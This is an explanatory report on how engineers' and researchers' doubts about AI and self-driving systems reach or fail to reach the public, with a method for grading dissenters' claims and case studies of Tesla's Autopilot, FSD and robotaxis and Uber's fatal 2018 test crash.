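# Internal Technical Dissent at AI Companies: How It Reaches or Fails to Reach the Public

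## What internal technical dissent is and how it leaves a company

Internal technical dissent occurs when engineers or researchers who build or test a company's system disagree with the company's position on what the system can do or how safe it is. That position may be a public statement, a promise to investors or a decision to release something. In March 2021, for instance, a director of Tesla's Autopilot software told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Elon Musk, the chief executive, had overstated what the cars could do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

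Such disagreements matter to outsiders because outsiders have little other information, especially about frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers deliberately release most of what anyone learns about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal duty. Employees supply information only in exceptional circumstances. A company's account can be accurate and still omit that the people who ran the tests drew a different conclusion from the results.

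### What counts as dissent

Kassing's 1997 paper on dissent in organisations, *Articulating, antagonizing, and displacing*, defines dissent as the expression of disagreement by employees who feel apart from their organisation. By that definition, an engineer who doubts a launch date becomes a dissenter only by telling someone. That person could be a manager, a colleague or a spouse, though none of those conversations brings the doubt any closer to the public.

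Engineers also argue as part of their job, and an argument becomes dissent only once the company has taken a position. What counts as dissent therefore changes when the company's position does. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models behave as intended, endorsed an essay by the chief executive, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). A researcher who repeats that remark inside Anthropic is agreeing with management. But as long as the company keeps training new models, the same researcher would be dissenting by arguing that it should stop.

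Doubt about what a system can do now is the easiest kind to check, because someone can run the system, whereas doubt about a promised date is a forecast, to be checked when the date arrives. Both can easily come up in one conversation. In January 2021 Musk was "highly confident" that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a human within the year. The DMV's memo about its March call with Tesla, quoted in Claims Journal (2021), described the cars as "at Level 2 currently", meaning that a human driver must supervise. An engineer could have accepted the Level 2 description and still believed that Tesla would meet the deadline.

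Doubts about safety are about how often and how badly a system fails, including in untested conditions. People can have these doubts because they think the system is very capable. The Tesla engineer thought that Musk overstated what the product could do, whereas the people who spoke to Mills in November 2026 described staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who feared that unreleased models had become too powerful to control. In its questions about whistleblowing policies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, lists misleading statements about capabilities and pressure to suppress safety concerns as separate reportable concerns.

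Technical dissent need not involve a crime. A court can decide whether a reported crime took place, but a company may be wrong about its own technology without breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a lab that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, which is plainly risky but may be legal. Dissent and reporting a crime overlap when executives tell investors something their engineers have told them is false, because that may be fraud.

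Staff who object on moral grounds to how their product is used often don't dispute how well it works. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel. Her reasons, reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), would hold even if every system performed as its makers describe. Google says that its work with Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". An objection can also be both moral and technical. In April 2026, more than 600 Google staff, according to Fortune (2026), signed a letter against classified military work for the United States. Their objection was mainly moral, but they added that AI systems "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse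 Classified Military AI Work*, 2026), which is a technical claim but too general to test.

### The routes to the public

Some dissent becomes public because a court, a regulator or a records law requires disclosure. Agencies keep notes of their conversations with companies, and public-records law lets anyone request them, though someone has to know to ask. PlainSite, a legal transparency group, got the Tesla memo under the California Public Records Act, according to Jalopnik's *'Elon’s Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'*, and published it 58 days after the call. The agency decides what to release and may redact trade secrets and other exempt material; the DMV redacted one sentence of the memo's central paragraph. California agencies have ten days, or 24 with an extension, to say whether they hold records that they must release, but no fixed deadline for releasing them, so two months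 is fairly quick. The released document is dated, official and not written for the press, which makes it hard to dismiss as a grievance. But it may be second-hand. The memo's best-known phrase, that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality", is a DMV official's summary of what the engineer said.

A lawsuit reaches further into a company because lawyers can demand internal emails and question engineers under oath before trial, in a deposition. Lying in a deposition is perjury, and the other side may cross-examine, so the testimony is usually better tested than what a journalist or an agency obtains. But American federal cases commonly take two or three years to get from complaint to trial, and the parties do not normally file deposition transcripts with the court until they need them for a motion or a hearing. The lawyers decide what anyone else sees until a transcript is filed, when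 the decision passes to the judge. If the parties settle, the transcript may stay in a law firm's files permanently.

A company with publicly traded shares in the United States must report to investors every quarter and every year and disclose the material risks to its business, roughly those a reasonable investor would want to know about. Its executives and lawyers choose the wording, and they face liability for false statements, which gives the text some weight. But a disagreement among engineers tends to appear, if at all, as a general sentence about products that may not perform as expected. More detail comes out when a share price falls and investors sue, since their complaints often quote former employees, identified only as confidential witnesses. Private companies do not have to file these public reports. Most frontier labs have been private for most of their history, although Anthropic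 listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2026.

A leak is disclosure to the press or public without the company's permission, and it can happen within days. The source chooses what to hand over, the journalist chooses what to print, and the company gets to comment. Mills's article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates that were still going on inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. With that many sources, the article is less likely to reflect the views of a single disgruntled employee. But the sources are anonymous, and a reader cannot tell whether "many employees" means a tenth of the research staff or most of it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe",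 and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. Leaked documents are stronger evidence than leaked opinions. Breese mentions training materials that reached The Intercept in 2022 and showed which Google AI tools Israeli ministries could use; anyone could compare those with Google's own description of the contract.

People who resign or sign an open letter choose when to speak and what to say. The delay is the time they spend trying to change things from inside, which for Liguori was about fourteen months. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and within days told the BBC that unless AI development slowed soon, there was "a strong chance" it would end humanity in the near term, as reported in The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Journalists can question a named insider, and someone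 who gives up a salary to speak is probably sincere. They may still be wrong, though, and people who leave can seldom lawfully take the test results with them.

Open letters have the same weakness. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to let staff voice concerns about risk, but offered no internal documents in support. Of its thirteen signatories, eight had left their companies, and six of those eight gave their names. Only one of the five who still worked at a lab did so.

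Sanctioned disclosure goes through a channel that the company has agreed to. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine one such channel in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An outside firm checks whether a lab is following its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. The reviewer may read internal reports and interview staff, who sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told senior management, so the evidence can be very good. The company largely decides how much of it to make public, from nothing, to a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every twelve months for the more ambitious companies, so an employee might wait a year to raise a doubt with a reviewer. The reviewer checks whether the lab follows its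 framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so an engineer's concern that the safety thresholds are too lax is outside the reviewer's remit.

### What keeps dissent inside

A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to share company secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals no secrets. Google DeepMind's staff in London have worked under a non-disparagement clause that lasts for life. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion of it, and one told the Washington Post that even if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (as relayed in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins, 2026). Within days, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. As Breese describes it, this promise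 is about enforcement and does nothing for people who still work there.

These contracts are effective because employees can lose money by refusing to sign. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years, and departing employees may have to sign to keep it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth by the AI Whistleblower Initiative's account. OpenAI dropped the terms in 2024.

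Court orders can keep the public from seeing an engineer's doubts even after a lawsuit has brought them out in documents or sworn testimony. Early in a case, the two sides commonly agree on a protective order, which lets each side mark documents and testimony as confidential, and a judge may later seal exhibits.

Much dissent never reaches a lawyer. *Walking the Plank*, a paper on experiments in speaking up about danger, separates people who withhold a safety concern from people who have none. An observer in the meeting cannot tell them apart. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes people who stay silent because they expect nothing to change from those who fear the consequences. A promise of protection might help the second group but would do little for the first. Alessia Vlasceanu, who interviewed AI engineers for a study at the University of Manchester,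 found that they knew and cared about the ethical problems and worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

It is uncertain how often AI workers keep their concerns to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The poll comes from the blog of Movchan Agency, and people who have kept quiet have more reason to answer than people who haven't. It is decent evidence that some workers stay silent, but not a reliable estimate of how many. Even if nobody at a company has objected, many employees may still have concerns.

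### How to judge whether a dissenter was right

In hindsight, a vague warning can be made to fit almost any outcome, so the same rule applies to every case, from Tesla to OpenAI. The specific claim is recorded with its date, in the dissenter's own words where they survive. The evidence that would settle it is named before anyone examines that evidence. The claim then receives one of four grades. It is borne out if later evidence supports it, partly borne out if the evidence supports only some of it or a weaker version, and not borne out if the evidence contradicts it. It is unresolved if the evidence is missing, sealed or ambiguous, or if the predicted date has not yet come. Coxon's "strong chance" in the "near term" specifies neither a probability nor a year, so it is unresolved and could remain so for a long time.

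The grade applies to the claim, not the person who made it. A settlement or a dismissal does not affect the grade, since either can follow a true or a false claim. Safety claims need particular care because neither a single accident nor a year without one shows whether a system was safe. Failure rates, near misses and investigators' findings are better evidence.

Suppose Halden, an imaginary maker of warehouse robots, announces in February that its machines will unload lorries without human help at all nine of its customers' sites by December. In March an engineer emails a manager that the robot drops one box in fifty, that every site will still need an attendant in December, and that somebody will get hurt if Halden removes the safety cages. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence: the March test logs, the December shift rosters, and the injury records of any site that removes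 its cage.

Two years later, the logs and rosters come out in a lawsuit. The robot was dropping one box in 48, so the claim about present capability is borne out. In December two sites ran without an attendant and seven did not, so the claim about the date is partly borne out. If all nine had run without one, it would count as not borne out. The warning about injuries may have been the most useful sentence the engineer wrote, but it stays unresolved because Halden kept the cages after reading the email, and the warning was never tested.

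## Tesla: engineers' doubts in regulators' files and sworn testimony

Tesla's engineers have described the limits of its driving software to a California regulator, to lawyers in three lawsuits over fatal crashes, and to reporters. Many were answering questions rather than raising objections, so not everything they said counts as dissent. But they made specific claims that anyone can now compare with what the cars later did.

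### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, a standards body, divides driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and is responsible for what the car does. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions while someone in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving and can stop the car safely without a human's help, though it may work only in certain places or weather. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could. Only Levels 4 and 5 count as unsupervised (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). Nobody can tell a car's level from a smooth demonstration, because a Level 2 car may go hundreds of miles without a mistake and still need the driver to catch the next one.

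Tesla has sold two main driver-assistance packages. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which costs more, also handles city streets and traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems, despite FSD's name, and Tesla warns on its website that FSD needs active supervision.

Tesla's robotaxis, a separate service from customers' own cars, began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee on board to watch for trouble. The first rides without a monitor started on 22 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026). By July such rides were available in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida (Juurikas, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*, 2026). On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari,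 in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether that total included miles with a monitor on board. Customers' own cars remain at Level 2. In October 2026 Tesla told investors that those cars would drive unsupervised by the "middle of next year", which Dow takes to mean the second quarter of 2027.

### The call with the California DMV

The DMV memo came out of a half-hour video call on 9 March 2021 about Tesla's trial of FSD on city streets. According to records that the California DMV (2021) released, the trial had 824 participants, 753 of them Tesla employees, who had driven about 153,000 miles in total. Officials asked CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software, to comment as an engineer on Musk's messages about reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. Miguel Acosta, who ran the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote down the answer about "engineering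 reality", then noted that the cars would have to travel one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach higher levels of automation. Even without a single intervention, the trial's 153,000 miles would have been far too few to show that Tesla had reached that rate.

Tesla's staff also told the officials that Musk was extrapolating from how fast the software was improving. They couldn't say whether the software would reach Level 5 by December at that rate.

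Acosta did not record which tweet Moore was contradicting. Jalopnik suggested it was one of two March tweets about a button for downloading the trial software. That seems unlikely, because the officials asked about the button separately and Tesla's staff declined to discuss it.

Aaron Greenspan of PlainSite requested the records on 12 April and received them on 6 May. He asked for notes of any telephone call in March between Acosta and Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, which suggests that he already knew or suspected that they had spoken. The DMV withheld some internal emails, arguing that officials would deliberate less frankly if the public could read them, so it is unknown how seriously its staff took Moore's answer. But on 21 April, before the records were released, Acosta wrote to Tesla, urging it to communicate clearly with customers and warning that misunderstanding the technology's limits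 could have "tragic consequences".

Moore's claim that Tesla was at Level 2 was correct, and so was the claim that Musk's messages about 2021 did not match the engineering, since Tesla's cars were still at Level 2 when the year ended. Moore's threshold of one or two million miles between interventions remains unresolved. Tesla does not publish how often people step in to help its driverless cars, though some interventions appear in federal crash reports. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, identifies five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them after 22 January 2026. The driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September. Three interventions over that distance would be about one per 650,000 miles, and crash reports omit interventions that did not end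 in a crash. Either Moore's threshold was stricter than a service confined to a few cities needs, or Tesla went ahead without meeting it.

The memo supports the view that Tesla's cars would not drive themselves by the promised date, but nobody from Tesla told the DMV that they never would. In January 2026, passengers in Austin began riding with no monitor in the car. Musk's promise has therefore come true for some robotaxi passengers, about four years late, but not for the people who bought the cars. Some of those owners may wait much longer. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company skipped a leading shareholder question for its October 2026 call, about upgrades for cars with its older HW3 computer. Tesla still cannot offer paid driverless rides in California. *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California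 Permit* reports that the company had logged only 562 miles of autonomous testing with the state since 2016, and none after 2019.

### The 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through suburban streets and parking itself. It opened with the caption "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The New York Times reported in 2021, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during the filming. An engineer confirmed this account under oath in the summer of 2022.

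Ashok Elluswamy, by then director of Autopilot software, gave a deposition in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View. He testified that the car in a Tesla video promoting self-driving had followed a predetermined route using 3D maps, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies*, which describes a transcript that Reuters obtained. He said drivers had taken control during test runs, and a car trying to park itself had hit a fence in Tesla's car park. Asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, he answered, "It does not." The version of Autopilot in use had "no traffic-light-handling capability", according to transcript extracts in Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged*.

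Accounts differ on whether the deposition took place in June or July 2022. Reuters published it in January 2023, so the public waited about half a year for the testimony and more than six years for a named employee to explain the video. The transcript was still partly redacted, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*.

Elluswamy defended the video, testifying that it was never meant to show what customers could buy: "It was to portray what was possible to build into the system." He also saw no safety problem with Autopilot as long as drivers paid attention, and Tesla had told them to keep their hands on the wheel. The robotaxis of 2026 are evidence that Tesla could build something of the kind. But the caption was in the present tense, and viewers had no way of knowing that it described an ambition. Tesla's staff bore out Elluswamy's account of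 what production cars could not do in 2016 when they told the DMV, more than four years later, that they were still "firmly" at Level 2. Still, it is hard to call him a dissenter, because he disclosed the facts without objecting to how Tesla had presented them.

Tesla usually responds to crash lawsuits by saying that it warns drivers to stay alert. The warning only helps if an inattentive driver can take back control in time. Lawyers in the Huang case also asked the employee whom Tesla had designated as best qualified to testify about Autopilot what research the company had done before the crash on whether drivers could do this. "I'm not aware of any research specifically," the employee replied, according to a Reuters article that Carrier Management carried shortly before the trial date in March 2024, six years after the crash. Whether Tesla had done such research is unresolved, because the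 employee may not have known about it.

The lawyers also had an email from March 2016 in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, praised Autopilot to its chief engineer and copied in Musk. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. His praise is better evidence of the danger than most complaints would be. Tesla said that Huang had been playing a video game and could have avoided the crash by watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, blamed both his distraction and Autopilot's limitations, and found that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers had contributed.

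### Crossing traffic and the Banner case

Jeremy Banner died in Florida in 2019 when his Model 3 drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway, about ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. Another Tesla driver, Joshua Brown, had died in a similar crash in 2016. Two Tesla engineers, Chris Payne and Nicklas Gustafsson, explained in 2021 depositions why Banner's car had not reacted. Payne testified that Tesla knew traffic might cross the road, but that "the Autopilot at the time was not designed to detect that". Multiple engineers testified that Tesla had made no changes to deal with crossing traffic in the nearly three years between the crashes. The depositions reached the public in August 2023, after Banner's widow quoted them in a court filing and Bloomberg wrote an article that the Press Herald carried. The filing also quoted a 2020 deposition in which Moore said Musk was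 closely involved in deciding how Autopilot should work.

Tesla replied that it had been open about this limitation, and the court record supports that. Before using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, Banner had to accept a message describing it as designed for highways with a central divider and "no cross-traffic". Judge Kuntz's appeal opinion quotes the message in full (Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*). That message and the car's failure to brake both bear out Payne's sworn account. The family's stronger argument was about design. Tesla let drivers switch Autosteer on where the message told them not to use it, although the NTSB had recommended after Brown's death that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads.

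The courts disagreed about how blameworthy that was. In 2023 the trial judge found it reasonable to conclude that Musk and Tesla's engineers were "acutely aware" of the problem (quoted in InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*) and allowed the family to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The appeal court reversed that decision in February 2025. Florida law requires negligence as serious as manslaughter for such an award, and Kuntz wrote that Tesla had met industry standards and repeatedly warned against misuse. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that led Tesla's appeal, maintains that the company's statements about Autopilot's future were aspirational and "have since proven true". They fairly describe a robotaxi in Austin in 2026, but not the 2018 car that Banner was driving.

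### Missing crash records and the Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S near Key Largo, Florida, and reached down for it. Autopilot was on, but McGee had overridden its 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator. The car went through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian but sounded no alert, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee admitted that he was responsible for watching the road and would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

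At the trial in July 2025 the jury watched part of a deposition by Akshay Phatak, an Autopilot firmware engineer. Asked whether Tesla kept records before 2018 comparing safety with and without Autopilot, Phatak replied, "We did not have a specific documentation for crashes, yes." Phatak also said that before March 2018 the company had not tracked crashes per mile with Autopilot on. The extracts come from trial notes that someone sent to CleanTechnica, which published them as *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*. Nearly all of them favour the plaintiffs, and they may leave out qualifications that Tesla's lawyers drew from Phatak.

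If Phatak was right, the testimony undercuts Tesla's early safety claims more than any single crash could. Musk had said in 2016 that a Tesla production car could drive more safely than a person. To know that, Tesla would have needed to count crashes and divide them by miles driven, which Phatak said it was not doing. Tesla might have relied on other data, such as simulations or airbag records. Phatak's claim is unresolved but probably true, because Tesla had a strong reason to show the jury records of crash rates if it had them. The notes give no date for the deposition. If Phatak gave it in this lawsuit, which began in April 2021, it stayed out of public view for at most about four years.

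In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla argues that McGee's negligence, not a design defect, caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. In support of Tesla, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against the punitive award on the ground that the jury held McGee primarily responsible. The case was before the federal appeals court in Atlanta when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, and there is no sign of a decision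 since.

### The Tesla Files and the data labellers

In May 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt began publishing stories from about 100 gigabytes of internal Tesla data, which it called the Tesla Files. The files included thousands of customer complaints from 2015 to March 2022, among them more than 2,400 about cars accelerating by themselves and more than 1,500 about braking. Tesla accused a former employee of stealing confidential data. The complaints are weak evidence of a defect, because a driver who presses the wrong pedal may sincerely report that the car sped up by itself. They also do not show what Tesla's engineers thought. Lukasz Krupski, the former service technician who supplied the files, told the BBC that neither the hardware nor the software was ready. His claim is unresolved because he did not specify what they would have to do to be ready.

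The ten people who spoke to Reuters for an investigation published on 28 May 2026 had worked much more closely with the software. Nine were former data labellers, who had marked up video from customers' cars so that Tesla could train FSD on it, and one was a former self-driving engineer. In the version published by Carrier Management (2026), they described FSD failing to pull over for emergency vehicles and narrowly missing children. Seven of the labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. Reuters did not see the videos. Labellers also watch clips that managers assign to them rather than a random sample of journeys, so although they know a lot about how FSD fails, they have little evidence of how often it does.

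Musk had long dismissed the detailed local mapping that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does before it enters a city. But two former employees said that for weeks before Tesla unveiled its Cybercab robotaxi at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove the prototypes every night from 6 p.m. until dawn to film the route, and labellers spent hundreds of hours tagging kerbs and road markings. They described similar work before the Austin launch, when the Utah labelling office doubled to about 300 people. "You can't get creative outside of that," one said of the Austin zone. The public learned of the studio preparations 19 months after the event. Tesla did not respond to Reuters's questions. The mapping claim cannot be settled without internal records, although Elluswamy's testimony about the 2016 video makes it easier to believe.

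Four of the former employees also told Reuters that expanding the service safely could take years. Musk predicted in July 2025 that robotaxis would be available to half the American population by the end of that year, and he was badly wrong. But the fleet then grew quickly. A crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites, which may include cars with human drivers, rose from about 50 cars in Austin in the spring of 2026 to more than 1,300 across all of Tesla's robotaxi cities by December. Tesla has expanded faster than the former employees implied, but their forecast remains unresolved because it was about safe expansion, which has to be judged from the crash figures.

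An engineer who had reviewed Tesla's crash data for years called the company's safety claims "bullshit". In 2025, Tesla executives were telling investors that a car on Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that Tesla had counted only its own crashes in which an airbag went off, and compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are much milder. When a University of Michigan researcher used airbag crashes for both sides, Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three. Even that figure is too high, because the average Tesla is about four years old, the average American car is nearly thirteen, and newer cars of any make crash less. These findings support the engineer's criticism of the ten-times claim, but it is still unknown whether FSD with an attentive driver is any safer than the driver alone.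 Within three weeks of the Reuters article, two senators asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to examine Tesla's figures (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### How often the robotaxis crash

Carmakers must report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far the cars have driven. The mileage figures below come from Tesla's announcements and estimates based on them.

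| Robotaxis | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on board, June 2025 to January 2026 | 14 | about 800,000 | about 57,000 |
| No monitor, January to August 2026 | 18 | about 1 million | about 55,000 |
| No monitor, September 2026 | 6 | nearly 1 million | about 160,000 |

The count of 14 is from CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, and the driverless crash figures are from Motorhead's reading of the NHTSA data. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 4 September, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and had nearly doubled that by the end of the month. Motorhead concluded that crashes were growing faster than mileage. Based on Tesla's milestones, however, the driverless cars went about three times as far per crash in September as before. But six crashes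 are too few to establish a trend, and some reports may arrive late.

Elluswamy, now one of Tesla's most senior executives, told investors in July 2026 that its unsupervised cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", Smart Cities Dive reported. He added that any crash reports were of other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis. Nine crashes followed in August and six in September, including one that put someone in hospital. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Calculating its crash rate would also require the Cybercab's own mileage.

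These rates are hard to compare with those of human drivers because crash counts differ in what they include. In February 2026, critics used Tesla's own estimate for human drivers to argue that its robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often. Tesla had also reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for customers using Autopilot, a figure quoted by Fortune (2026). That figure covers only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the robotaxi figure covers every crash Tesla reported to NHTSA, including several that only damaged property. Comparing the two directly would imply, implausibly, that a Tesla with a customer at the wheel is more than 100 times safer than one with a trained monitor on board. The robotaxi reports can also include events that few human drivers would report, such as hitting a pothole. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla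 Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 report in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

Robotaxis also work mostly in cities, where crashes are more frequent per mile, while national averages for human drivers include long stretches of motorway. A fair comparison would use the same cities and the same kinds of crash, and Waymo publishes one. It reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to June 2026. Waymo is assessing its own cars, but unlike Tesla, it publishes its research in peer-reviewed journals. Tesla's driverless fleet has also driven far fewer miles. American drivers cover more than 80 million miles for every person killed on the road, so even 10 million miles without a death would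 be almost no evidence of how often Tesla's robotaxis will kill someone.

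## Uber and Cruise: warnings inside two robotaxi programmes

An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, five days after Uber's executives received a written warning from a manager. In October 2023, a self-driving car from Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. More than 100 Cruise employees learned of the dragging within hours, yet the company left it out of its first briefings to state and federal regulators.

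### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the unit's head, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers, according to The Information, a technology news site. In the 890-word email, he complained that Uber's cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and wrote that a car had been damaged almost every second day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He blamed both the technology and the operators, who sat at the wheel ready to take over. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his complaint that several operators "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained" and that Uber rarely dismissed those who kept breaking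 the rules.

Miller had raised concerns before. After an Uber car nearly caused a crash in November 2017, he wrote a report and pressed for an investigation, but was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures*. When a car swerved onto the pavement in Pittsburgh, the company by his account "essentially ignored" the incident for days, until he reported it to other managers. He asked Uber to run fewer cars, put more than one person in each, and let junior staff halt testing if they saw a safety problem. He left the company three days after sending the email, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*.

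### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what followed. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

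The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so would lessen the impact but not prevent it. Uber was relying on the operator to step in. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

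An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The car, a modified Volvo, also came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set this to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

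The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

### Miller's claims and the investigators' findings

| Miller's claim | What the NTSB found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A car was damaged nearly every other day in February | 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in about 18 months | Unresolved |
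| Some operators lacked proper vetting or training | Uber often skipped its own drug tests, but the operator's experience and knowledge were not factors in the crash | Partly borne out |
| Repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal | Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine | Unresolved |
| Each car needed more than one person | Removing the second operator took away a safeguard and gave the first more to do | Borne out |
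| The technology was causing accidents | The software's limitations and Uber's braking design made testing more dangerous | Partly borne out |
| Uber needed a culture rooted in safety | Uber's safety culture was inadequate and contributed to the crash | Borne out |

Miller's figure for February implies about 14 damaged cars in one month, while the investigators' list averages two a month. The list excludes anything that happened while a person was driving, and Miller may have counted scrapes that nobody logged as incidents. The list also casts some doubt on whom he blamed, because another vehicle hit Uber's car in 33 of the 37 cases. But 25 of those were rear-end collisions, which a test car can cause by braking unexpectedly.

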